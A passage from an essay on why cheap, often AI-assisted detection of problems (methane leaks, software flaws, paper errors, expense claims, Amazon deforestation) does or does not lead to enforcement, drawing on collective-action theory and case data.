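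Selfish subjects would have solved no political puzzles, because each additional one raised the chance of fines by at most one in thirty, which was worth about 5 points to the solver. Yet Kamei and colleagues found that subjects kept up a high level of civic engagement when it cost little compared with the benefits, whereas contributions decline over time in most public goods experiments. Letting subjects see and comment on each other's efforts in circles of six helped further. A follow-up paper, *Civic Engagement as a Constraint on Corruption* (Kamei, Putterman and colleagues, 2024), found that civic engagement strongly curbed corruption when citizens could encourage one another in this way.

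This is good evidence that people will take on small civic tasks even at a private loss, which Olson's argument rules out. But one person in a group of 24 has far more influence than one person in a group of a million. The fines were also automatic once the group had solved enough puzzles. Nobody had to prosecute anyone, so the experiment left out the costs of imposing sanctions that remain in the road case.

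### An insurer with no reason to look

Another way to avoid free riding is to find an overseer with a large stake of its own. Insurers could fill this role because they pay when the firms they cover do bad work, though *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a case in which an insurer has no reason to monitor.

The firms in his model, such as radiology groups or audit practices, use AI for the work and employ people who may catch its mistakes. Clients can't tell which firms have kept their staff's skills up, because AI writes fluent reports for all of them. A competent firm can set itself apart by promising damages for any mistake that gets through, since it expects to pay less often than an incompetent one. An underwriter that insures part of this liability can audit the firm's training logs, drills and staffing, though a more precise audit costs more.

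Bauer proves that an underwriter acting alone never chooses to audit if auditing has any cost above zero. In the equilibrium he studies, only competent firms make the promise. If the underwriter charges the whole profession one rate, these firms pay as if they were average, and the underwriter keeps the difference. An audit would show that they deserve a lower premium. With Bauer's illustrative numbers, an underwriter that never audits pays out 26 cents of each premium dollar in claims, and one that audits perfectly pays out 80. If the underwriter bases its rate on only the firms that make the promise, the premium already reflects their competence, so an audit costs money without changing anything.

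Cheaper auditing doesn't end the undersupply of audits, because an underwriter that charges everyone the same rate would turn down even a free one. Yet the firm and the underwriter would jointly gain from some auditing, and any gains to clients would strengthen the case for it. So when the price of audits falls, more auditing becomes worth doing, but the underwriter doesn't do any more of it.

Bauer's result assumes that the underwriter doesn't screen applicants, that nothing it learns reaches clients and, most importantly, that auditing doesn't reduce the claims it expects to pay. The last assumption fails for many real insurers. An insurer that can prevent fires by inspecting the wiring has a good reason to inspect, and would do so more if inspections were cheaper. Likewise, a company that guaranteed the road contract would check invoices if it had to repay overcharges and could prevent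 them by checking. The result does apply to overseers who collect the same fee whatever they find, or who earn more by not looking. As a remedy, Bauer proposes a disclosure or documentation standard that lets firms pay the underwriter for an audit if they value one.

### What the optimists can reply

Several parties can split the $12,875. A newspaper that investigates the road contract pays only for detection and interpretation, which used to cost $37,500 and now cost $375. A local paper could recover that from a few new subscribers. The council and the courts already pay staff to do the remaining work, although those staff may have other cases waiting.

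Partial savings also let groups that could never have paid $50,000 fund an inquiry. An association of 1,000 residents stands to recover $20,000 for its members, so it has reason to pay $12,875 for the whole inquiry. Olson called a group "privileged" when its members' private interests already lead them to provide the good, so that no dilemma remains (Heckathorn 1996). The association qualifies if it can act as a single member of the city, which requires it to have already persuaded its own members to pay their dues.

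Publishing the overcharge can also punish the contractor without any official sanction. Other cities that read about it can hire someone else, and they will do so to save their own money, so this kind of punishment has no second-order free-rider problem. It works against a contractor with competitors, but much less well against a tax office or the only water company in town, whose customers can't leave. For these monopolies, as with the public records Krier proposes, deterrence depends on voters or courts.

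Finally, deliberation and sanction may take less work too, as AI drafts legal filings or governments automate some penalties. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks like these. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects automation to come sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have and eventually take over every task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.

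Some of the human work that remains in oversight is there by choice. A city may keep jurors and councillors even where a firm would switch to a cheaper machine, because its residents want people to make these decisions. If AI took over nine-tenths of deliberation and sanction and also made that part 100 times cheaper, the road inquiry would cost about $1,740, more than the combined stakes of 86 residents.

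## What happened where finding problems became almost free?

The road inquiry is hypothetical, but finding problems already costs very little in a few real fields, and we have records of what people did with the findings.

### Methane leaks

Methane causes about a third of today's global warming. It stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade, so stopping a large leak slows warming within years. The leak may come from a worn pipeline or a flare (a flame that burns off unwanted gas) that the wind has blown out. Everyone gains from the repair, but a particular company has to make it.

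The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System in 2023 to find these leaks by satellite and tell the governments and companies concerned, free of charge. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) describes how it works. Satellites that cover wide areas at low resolution show where methane levels are high. Higher-resolution satellites trace the gas to a particular site, and others that pass over daily help establish when the release began and ended. AI models trained on thousands of examples that analysts labelled by hand search the images for plumes. The satellites miss leaks smaller than about 100 kilograms an hour.

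With AI's help, UNEP's analysts can process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN news release. The AI-assisted process flagged 80 to 85% of confirmed leaks before an expert looked at them. An analyst still checks every flag before UNEP sends an alert, so detection still costs money, but the governments that receive the alerts don't pay for it.

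Global Issues' *COP29* (2024) reports that UNEP had sent 1,200 notifications in two years and received replies to 1% of them. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said some of the repairs would have been a matter of "screwing bolts tighter". The response rate had risen to 12% by October 2025 and was 13% in June 2026, when Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UNEP, partners ramp up efforts to address major methane leaks* announced a campaign to reach 80% by 2030.

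Part of the early rise in the response rate may come from a change in counting. UNEP used to send an alert for each plume, but in 2025 it began to group plumes by source. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 plumes from about 1,500 sources, or nearly four per source. If the first 1,200 alerts had a similar ratio, they came from about 320 sources, and a dozen responses could have covered nearly 4% of those. The response rate would then have risen about threefold instead of twelvefold, which is still a large improvement.

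UNEP counts a response when officials send back detailed information about the release, even if nobody has stopped it. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues had such information for about 170 sources, and nearly 25 of them, about one in seven, had stopped leaking for good. If that ratio held, an 80% response rate across the 1,500 sources would mean 1,200 responses and about 180 repairs.

The number of repairs has since grown. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports 41, and *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports 46 in 13 countries by November. That is about 3% of the sources in the UNEP team's count, but some of the repaired leaks were very large. Bloomberg Philanthropies cites a leak in Algeria that had lasted for decades. Repairing it had the same near-term effect as taking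 half a million cars off the road each year.

UNEP compares the total benefit to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. But the tonnage behind such comparisons appears to be what the sources released before they stopped. Baker, for example, reports that the 41 sources had emitted 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. The benefit depends on how much more they would have emitted without the alerts, which is harder to estimate.

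Some of these emissions would have stopped anyway. UNEP includes both cases where its alerts helped stop the emissions and cases where they only verified that the emissions had stopped. One case was a flare in Libya that strong winds put out in June 2025. The release lasted about four hours. UNEP aims to send alerts within 15 days of an observation, so the operator had probably relit the flare before hearing from UNEP. In Iraq, the largest source to stop in the first half of 2026 did so because operators moved production to a newer facility.

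### Why most methane alerts led to nothing

Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues partly defend the low number of repairs. According to the replies they received, most of the plumes came from short releases that the rules allow, such as planned maintenance and emergency venting, so there may be nothing left to fix by the time an alert arrives. Other operators had made only temporary repairs or faced work that would take months or years.

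But this evidence comes only from those who replied. An official can easily answer an alert about a release the country permitted, but has reason to keep quiet if the national oil company has ignored a broken valve for months. The unanswered alerts may therefore include a larger share of fixable leaks than the answered ones.

Lack of equipment doesn't explain the unanswered alerts very well either. Yemen has almost no methane detectors, yet it answers every alert, and its officials have shut down fields when repairs failed. A team in Kazakhstan found a leaking valve by looking, listening, smelling and applying soap foam. The United States received alerts about 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and responded to 2% of them, according to Baker. Turkmenistan responded to 21%, and Argentina, Mexico and Brazil to all of theirs. Bloomberg Philanthropies counts ten countries that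 have reached an 80% response rate.

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, recommends a five-step response in *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. A government official classifies the alert by urgency, then notifies the operator. The operator finds the source and repairs it or submits a plan. The official verifies this, follows up if necessary, and records the case. The whole process should take 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 for the least. Only the first two steps, which together take two to six days, consist mainly of passing on information.

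The IEA's non-binding guidance advises governments to give their officials clear legal authority to make operators reply, hand over information and carry out repairs, along with enough resources to follow up. The Argentine province of Neuquén, which owns its natural resources under the national constitution, shows why authority matters. When it received an alert, it sent inspectors, so it did not have to rely on UNEP's satellite image and the operator's conflicting account. The inspectors found that the operator had vented gas without burning it, contrary to its first report. Under pressure from the province, the operator committed to better maintenance, and UNEP has detected no plumes there since.

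### Software flaws

The closest software equivalent of a methane leak is a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that lets an attacker break in. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and software makers access to its models so they can find these flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and inspect. The maintainers of these projects are often unpaid volunteers, even when large companies depend on their work.

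A model can search a program for suspicious code in very little time. Someone must then confirm that the flaw is real and report it privately. The maintainers have to reproduce the problem, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these cases, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the totals as of 2 November:

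| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, excluding those withdrawn or marked as duplicates, down from about 9% two months earlier. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gave the earlier counts as 202 fixed and 2,096 reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Over the two months, the number awaiting a fix more than doubled, while the number fixed rose by 15.

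The ledger may show few fixes partly because fixing takes time. More than half of the 4,866 open reports entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers had had them for only a few weeks. Anthropic also updates the ledger in occasional batches, and the ledger probably misses some fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Such entries usually appear once a fix is available. Some of the duplicates may also be good news, since Garrity thinks that other people discover and fix the same flaws while findings wait.

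The ledger also leaves out most of what Glasswing's partners do. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it never includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. This omission could be large. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, over three times the ledger's total for all findings. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the companies have fixed. But a company that finds a flaw in its own product has engineers to assign to it and could lose customers if it isn't fixed, so the company is likely to have a better record of fixing flaws than an unpaid maintainer.

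### The work of checking the findings

Anthropic's account suggests that checking possible flaws was a bottleneck, as well as fixing them. In early October it had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". So it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. It also released a scanner that maintainers can use to search their code and sort through the results themselves.

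This saves Anthropic time but gives maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published, he rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had nine left to assess. About three-quarters of the reports he had finished checking were therefore false alarms. The ledger lists a true-positive rate of 94.2%, which means about one finding in seventeen should be false. One project is too small a sample to refute that figure, and curl may be unusually hard to find flaws in. But the rate that matters to Stenberg is the one among the reports he receives, and other maintainers also get large numbers of low-quality reports.

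In the terms used for the road inquiry, AI has made detection easy here but left much of the interpretation to people. If AI systems could reliably confirm a flaw, write the fix and test it, maintainers would have much less to do, and the backlog might shrink as quickly as it grew. For now, someone who trusts the software still has to decide whether to trust the change.

Not every flaw needs an urgent fix, either. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. If maintainers knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, they could postpone fixing most of the others at little risk. They usually don't, so a correctly ranked list would help them more than a longer one. The number exploited may be low partly because attackers gain less from flaws that many users have already patched, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

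Garrity is a harsh critic of Glasswing, and his employer sells information about vulnerabilities, but he accepts that AI is good at finding them. He complains that the results don't match the launch announcement. By his count, Anthropic's 442 flaws make up about 0.5% of the 93,450 that appeared in the public catalogue this year up to 9 November. Defenders therefore had to deal with far more flaws than Glasswing found, so the project's fixes are a poor guide to how well they coped overall.

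### Errors in scientific papers

Scientific papers are harder to correct, because the person best placed to correct a paper is often the one the correction would embarrass. A 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils became well known for suggesting that people's exposure came close to a safety limit. To calculate the limit for a 60-kilogram adult, the study multiplied 60 by 7,000 nanograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, so the estimated exposure was actually about a tenth of the limit. A human reader noticed the mistake, and the study was corrected. The correction stated that the error did not affect the overall conclusion.

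Language models can catch this kind of slip in seconds. The case inspired the Black Spatula Project, in which volunteers use AI to look for errors in published papers. YesNoError set out to scan many more papers and post the results online. The models check whether the arithmetic works, whether figures in the text match those in the tables, and whether the methods support the conclusions. Arithmetic is easy to verify, but specialists often disagree about whether a method suits a question, so false alarms are common and take expert time to rule out.

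Even a correct flag doesn't change the published record until the authors or the journal act. Authors gain little from admitting a mistake, and an editor who investigates one takes on unpaid work and perhaps a quarrel. Anyone can post a criticism online, which may be enough to warn other researchers, but someone who downloads the paper from the journal might not see it. The flame-retardant paper was a comparatively easy case because nobody could dispute the error and newspapers had already covered the study.

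### Expense claims in Brazil's Congress

Serenata de Amor, a crowdfunded project that Brazilian programmers and volunteers started in 2016, is the closest of these cases to the road inquiry. Members of Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, can claim back expenses such as meals, fuel and travel, and the Chamber publishes the claims. The volunteers wrote a program called Rosie to search the claims for patterns such as meals that cost far more than usual, or purchases on the same day in cities too far apart for one person to visit.

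The rules cover a member's own meals but not those of guests, so an unusually large restaurant bill is suspicious but doesn't prove a violation. A volunteer had to open the scanned receipt to see what it listed. The project then filed hundreds of formal complaints with the Chamber in early 2017. It also had Rosie post suspicious claims on Twitter, where voters could see them and question the member directly. Some members paid money back.

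The sums in a single case were often small, sometimes no more than the price of a lunch, so the project is good evidence that enthusiasts will do oversight even when they gain almost nothing from it, as Oliver's reply to Olson would predict. The volunteers could search every claim, but only the Chamber, whose members had made the claims, could rule that a claim broke its rules.

### Who received the findings

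| Findings | Who receives them | What the recipient gains by acting | Who can compel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane leaks | Officials and oil and gas companies | Sometimes gas to sell | The state, if its law allows |
| Flaws in open-source software | Maintainers, often unpaid | Little beyond their reputation | Usually nobody |
| Flaws in a company's own software | The company | A safer product | The company's managers |
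| Errors in papers | Authors and journals | Little, and perhaps embarrassment | The journal |
| Expense claims | The Chamber and the public | Little for the Chamber | The Chamber |

Findings seem most likely to lead to action when they reach someone who gains from acting and can order it. Yemen's contact for methane alerts works inside the national oil company, which can send a crew to the leak or close the field. Neuquén owns the gas that its operator was wasting. Brazil's environmental agency can fine landowners when satellites detect illegal forest clearing, but it does not own the land.

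This pattern has exceptions, because power over the operator isn't enough if nobody who has it wants to use it. Turkmenistan's state gas company also controls its own pipelines and has repaired several after alerts, but the country answers only about a fifth of the alerts it receives. The United States has regulators, courts and a large technical workforce, but it answers almost none.

Operators can sell the methane they capture, and UNEP describes many repairs as cheap or even profitable. Where a repair pays for itself, an alert may be all that was missing, which could be why some operators fixed their leaks within days. But a repair can still cost an operator more than the gas it saves. Suppose a repair costs $20,000, saves the operator $15,000 worth of gas and prevents $1 million of damage to everyone else. The operator loses $5,000 by making it, even if the alert is free.

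A low response rate can also coexist with real gains. UNEP's alerts helped stop some very large leaks, a few of which had gone on for years, and it would be odd to call the system a failure because it also found a thousand others. When detection gets cheaper, the percentage of findings that lead to action can fall without anything getting worse. If a repair crew can fix ten leaks a year and satellites find 20, the crew fixes 50% of them. If better satellites find 200, the crew fixes only 5%, but it still fixes ten and can now choose the largest. The most important measure is how much harm people prevent, which is also the hardest to determine.

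These four cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often cheap detection leads to action. They are visible because UNEP, Anthropic, the Brazilian Chamber and scientific journals publish a good deal of information, unlike many institutions, and because a wide gap between findings and fixes makes a better news story than a narrow one. None has a comparison group of similar problems that nobody reported. They are better evidence for a narrower claim, that making detection almost free does not by itself ensure action.

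The methane case also suggests that working with governments helps. UNEP attributes part of the rise in responses to its own work with them. By late 2025, 25 countries had named officials to receive the alerts, and UNEP's staff were in regular contact with them. Grouping the plumes by source helped these officials see which leaks to deal with first. None of this required better detection. Martin Krause, who directs UNEP's climate work, thinks "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them", so the campaign for an 80% response rate will spend much of its effort on training officials and supporting national oil companies.

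## Who has the power and the staff to act on what is found?

Training helps officials only if they can make somebody act. If a resident proves from the city's invoices that the road contractor charged for asphalt it never laid, recovering the money still takes four things besides the proof.

Acting on a finding requires the right to compel records, because the contractor holds the delivery notes and bank statements that would settle the case. Somebody also needs standing, meaning that a court or regulator has to accept their complaint. American federal courts, for example, usually turn away taxpayers who object to how Congress spends money, because each taxpayer's share of the loss is so small. Somebody must also be able to impose penalties, and whoever holds these powers needs the staff and budget to use them.

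Having some of the four is often not enough. A newspaper may have excellent reporters but can't fine anyone. Many ombudsmen can demand documents but can only recommend a remedy.

### Satellites over the Amazon

Brazil has had cheap detection of illegal forest clearing for two decades, but its willingness to punish the clearing has varied a great deal, so its experience can show how much difference enforcement makes.

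Landowners in the Brazilian Amazon need a permit to clear forest and may clear at most 20% of a property. The federal environmental agency, IBAMA, enforces these rules. Until 2004 it relied on its own intelligence and an anonymous hotline, which McCubbins and Schwartz would call a fire alarm. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, then built a satellite patrol called DETER, which compares images of the same place on two dates and alerts IBAMA where forest has disappeared.

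Officers who visit the site can issue a fine, seize or destroy machinery, or impose an embargo, which bans commercial use of the cleared land. To seize or burn expensive tractors, they usually have to arrive before the clearing is done, because the tractors rarely stay on the site afterwards. Officers who arrive later can usually still issue a fine, but offenders seldom pay.

### A natural experiment with clouds

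Forest clearing fell by nearly 85% in less than a decade after Brazil's 2004 plan against deforestation, but the fall alone doesn't show that enforcement caused it. Comparing places with more and less enforcement doesn't show whether it worked either, because the environmental agency, IBAMA, sends officers where clearing is worst. Places with many fines therefore tend to have a lot of clearing, even if the fines work.

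Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2019), in *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, got around this problem by using variation in cloud cover. Clouds block the view of DETER's cameras, so when a municipality is overcast, DETER issues no alerts there and IBAMA sends fewer officers, however much forest is being cleared. Cloud cover varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to landowners' plans, so some municipalities get less enforcement than others, effectively at random.

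The study followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. Since there were no records of where officers went, Assunção and colleagues measured enforcement by counting deforestation fines, which officers issue almost every time they find an illegal clearing. They first found that a typical increase in cloud cover (one standard deviation) reduced fines by nearly a quarter of the average. They then measured how the changes in fines caused by clouds affected clearing the following year. The figures for clearing came from PRODES, a separate annual survey that uses sharper images from the dry season.

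Each fine fewer raised the next year's clearing by a factor of *e*<sup>0.0743</sup>, or nearly 8%. The average municipality had 9.87 fines a year. Halving enforcement removes about 4.9 of them, which multiplies clearing by

*e*<sup>0.0743 × 9.87/2</sup> ≈ 1.44.

So halving monitoring and enforcement raises deforestation by an estimated 44%.

This method fails if clouds affect clearing in some other way. Rain could cause this, since cloudy years are often wet and wet forest is hard to burn. Assunção and colleagues therefore adjusted for rainfall, temperature, crop prices, lasting differences between municipalities and clouds in the PRODES images. The estimate also extrapolates somewhat, because a typical swing in cloud cover changes enforcement by a quarter rather than a half. But neighbouring municipalities also lost less forest when enforcement rose, so landowners don't seem to have simply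 moved their clearing next door. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023), the version published in an economics journal, again concludes that enforcement works.

Clouds only hide the clearing. They don't change the law or the number of officers at IBAMA, yet they made enforcement much less effective. Cheap detection can therefore be very valuable to an agency that is ready to act, which supports the optimists' case.

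### The same satellites with less enforcement

Under Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, satellites kept monitoring the Amazon, but the government was less willing to act and stopped penalising landowners on satellite evidence. ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026) reports that clearing in the Amazon rose by about 60% during those years.

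The mapping project MapBiomas (2022) compared its deforestation alerts for Brazil with official enforcement records. From January 2019 to March 2022, federal agencies had taken recorded action on 2.17% of the alerts. These covered 13.1% of the deforested area, so the average clearing that drew a federal response was about six times the average size. Focusing on large clearings is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it means the share of alerts understates how much of the deforestation the agencies addressed. Some states did more than the federal government. Mato Grosso had acted on or authorised 29.5% of its alerts, while Pará, which had the most alerts, had done so for 1.8%.

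According to Mongabay (2026), an environmental news site, a MapBiomas researcher said that enforcement actions or clearing permits covered 5% of the deforested land in 2019, compared with 65% from 2019 to 2025. These figures can't be compared with the 2.17%, because they measure area instead of alerts and include land that the owner had permission to clear.

The two figures are hard to compare even with each other, since one covers only 2019 and the other covers seven years, including 2019. MapBiomas' *RAD2025* puts the area cleared over the seven years at 10.9 million hectares, including 1.2 million in 2019. If the share for 2019 is still 5%, the share for the other six years must average about 73%, even though three of them were under Bolsonaro. It seems more likely that agencies later acted on old clearings, or that better records of permits raised the total. Enforcement has almost certainly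 increased, but not necessarily thirteenfold.

### Embargoes from a desk

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in January 2023 and restored penalties for forest clearing detected by satellite. The most important is the remote embargo, which IBAMA can impose without visiting the land. IBAMA had used remote embargoes since 2016, but Lula's environment minister, Marina Silva, expanded their use because the agency had so few inspectors. Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026) reports that IBAMA has 750 inspectors for the whole country. Even if all of them worked in the Amazon, each would have about 5,600 square kilometres to watch.

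An embargo on land hurts offenders more than a fine. They usually pay less than 5% of a fine's value, and many pay nothing because their appeals outlast the time limit. An embargo takes effect at once, and other businesses do part of the enforcing to protect themselves. Banks stop lending against the land, and slaughterhouses and grain traders that want to avoid illegal deforestation stop buying from it.

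Remote embargoes are also cheaper, according to figures that IBAMA's acting president, Jair Schmitt, gave Mongabay:

| | On the ground | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes per agent per day | 2 | up to 10 |
| Cost per hectare | about 50 reais ($10) | 3.54 reais ($0.70) |

IBAMA issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering 500,000 hectares, and about half of them are remote. If remote embargoes are of average size, replacing them all with visits would cost about 11.6 million reais ($2.3 million) and take about 800 extra working days a year, or roughly one day per inspector. That seems too little to explain why IBAMA defends remote embargoes so strongly. The figures may leave out planning, or travel to the most distant sites, but speed and safety are probably the bigger advantages. In March 2025, a group of 30 people ambushed five agents on Indigenous land in Amazonas state and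 burned one of their vehicles.

### Why clearing fell to a record low

In October 2026 the government reported that the Amazon had lost 3,335 square kilometres of forest in the 12 months to July. The Brazilian Report's *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon hits a record low* (2026) notes that this was 41.8% less than a year earlier, 71% less than in 2022 and below the previous record low of 4,571 square kilometres, set in 2012.

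Enforcement could plausibly explain much of this. In the cloud study, doubling the average number of fines would cut clearing by about half. But that study ended in 2016 and measured fines, which mostly came from visits by officers, so it doesn't show how well remote embargoes work.

At the same time, Lula's government gave more money to Amazon municipalities that reduced their forest loss, offered cheap credit to sustainable businesses and set out to protect public forests that had no designated use. The MapBiomas researcher also credits better monitoring and growing demand for products that don't come from deforested land.

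INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* (2026) reports that clearing also fell 23.8% in the Cerrado, a savanna where owners can legally clear much more of their land than in the Amazon. That suggests part of the fall has causes that affect farmers everywhere, such as buyers' demands or national credit rules. But the fall in the Amazon was much steeper, as one would expect if enforcement against illegal clearing mattered. Nobody has yet separated these causes as carefully as the cloud study did for the earlier period.

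The record also covers only land where nearly all the forest is gone. Fire, logging and drought have damaged about 40% of the Amazon, and in recent years this damage has spread faster than clearing.

### The campaign against remote embargoes

Landowners who lose from an embargo have a strong reason to organise. After IBAMA embargoed 544 rural properties in Altamira, in Pará, politicians and agribusiness representatives from the state travelled to the capital in May 2025 to protest. Lucio Mosquini, a member of Congress, introduced a bill that would require IBAMA to notify landowners and let them respond before an embargo took effect. Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026) reports that inspectors would also have to confirm the clearing on the ground.

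Support for the bill grew after 1 April 2026, when banks had to start using PRODES data in decisions about rural loans, according to the Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense (2026). The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill on 20 May. Schmitt said the bill could jeopardise about 70% of IBAMA's actions in the Amazon, partly because it also restricts the seizure and destruction of machinery.

The Senate has moved more slowly. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that it went on 18 August to a senator from Lula's party for a report. A separate bill would make embargoes easier to lift once an owner starts to restore the land. The Senate's agriculture committee approved it in June, according to Senado Federal's *Aprovado projeto que facilita desembargo de áreas em recuperação ambiental* (2026).

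Lula won re-election in October with 51.78% of the vote. But his supporters warn that a Congress where the far right and agribusiness are gaining strength could weaken forest protection (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Environmentalists celebrate Lula's reelection in Brazil*).

As Olson would expect, the landowners who lose credit and buyers are better organised than the many people who each gain a little from a standing forest. When detection was weak, these landowners had less need to change the law because they expected to escape notice. Cheap detection may shift their effort from hiding the clearing to removing the power to punish it.

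But the bill's supporters fairly complain that a landowner whom IBAMA embargoes by mistake can lose access to credit before anyone has heard their side.

### Can sanctions be automated?

In the road inquiry, deliberation and sanction made up almost all of the cost once analysis was cheap. If an agency could automate them too, the optimists' argument would be much stronger. A remote embargo comes close to that, but people still make the decision.

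*Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima, 2026), the environment ministry's reply to senators who objected to the embargoes, describes the process. Experts interpret the satellite images. IBAMA then compares each cleared area with permit databases and a register in which landowners declare their boundaries. IBAMA can cover many plots with a single public notice. Owners can contest the embargo afterwards, and IBAMA must establish who was responsible before it fines anyone.

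The ministry cites a study of Mato Grosso in 2014 that found PRODES to be 94.5% accurate overall. PRODES missed 7% of clearings and wrongly included 1.5%. IBAMA's collective notices had covered parts of 3,830 properties in five states, so a 1.5% error rate would mean about 57 mistaken embargoes. That may be acceptable if IBAMA lifts them quickly. But the study covers one state in one year, and it tested whether the forest had gone, not whether the owner had a permit. An out-of-date permit database could lead to mistaken embargoes even if the images were perfect.

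Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly automated penalties can go wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to recover welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their income. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

The error came from dividing annual income evenly across fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would wrongly record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits. People could correct this by sending in old payslips, but if they didn't, the government could treat the average as fact and demand repayment.

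Checking cases by hand took staff time, so the government used to query only about 20,000 people a year. At its peak, the automated system sent about that many letters a week. In 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful because the woman's average income couldn't prove what she had earned in any particular fortnight. The government promised in 2020 to refund A$721 million, and a royal commission later found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

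| | Remote embargo | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What the data show | Forest has gone from a mapped plot | Income over a whole year |
| What makes it an offence or a debt | No permit for the clearing | Too much income in particular fortnights |
| Check before the sanction | Experts and permit databases | Often none by a person |
| Who has to find missing evidence | The agency at first, then the owner | The person who received the letter |
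| Immediate effect | The owner can't use or borrow against the plot | The person owes money |

Silva compared a remote embargo to a speeding ticket from a radar camera, which nobody expects a police officer to deliver by hand. The comparison holds when the instrument measures exactly what the law forbids. A speed camera does, a satellite image checked against a current list of permits nearly does, and Robodebt's average did not. Many of the wrongs collective oversight deals with, such as bribery or a badly reasoned decision, depend on intent or judgement, so no instrument measures them directly.

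Robodebt was cheap for the government partly because it moved the work of checking onto the people it accused, so society as a whole may have saved little or nothing. Stopping the scheme was a public good. Most of the debts were too small to justify a lawsuit, and when one woman did sue, the government cancelled her debt. A case reached a ruling only with the help of a publicly funded legal aid service.

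### Paying private enforcers

The law can also give private people a financial reason to enforce it. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. The share is 15 to 25% if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30% if it doesn't. Defendants can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

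If the Act covered the road contract, the $20 million overcharge could become $60 million in damages, of which the resident would receive between $9 million and $18 million. The resident's private stake would rise from $20 to at least $9 million, far more than the $12,500 that deliberation and sanction cost. The Act directly addresses the second-order free-rider problem by giving the resident standing and a share large enough to attract a lawyer who works for a percentage.

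People have responded to the incentive. The Justice Department counted 979 new whistleblower suits in the 2024 fiscal year and 1,297 in 2025, both records at the time. Settlements and judgments under the Act came to more than $6.8 billion in 2025, although defendants have appealed some of those judgments.

Most whistleblowers used to be insiders, such as a billing clerk who had seen the false invoices. Some are now outsiders who search public data for suspicious patterns. They have looked for businesses that received pandemic loans they didn't qualify for and for hospitals that bill Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, for unusually severe diagnoses. The department's totals don't show how many suits come from these data miners. AI should make their work much cheaper.

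Courts have been sceptical of statistics alone. Integra Med Analytics, a data-analysis company, sued a Texas hospital group after finding that the group's hospitals recorded certain lucrative diagnoses far more often than other hospitals did. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, because the hospitals might have been quicker to follow new billing guidance. Medical records could have settled the question. An insider may already have seen such records, but a whistleblower who hasn't can normally compel a company to produce them only after the suit survives a motion to dismiss.

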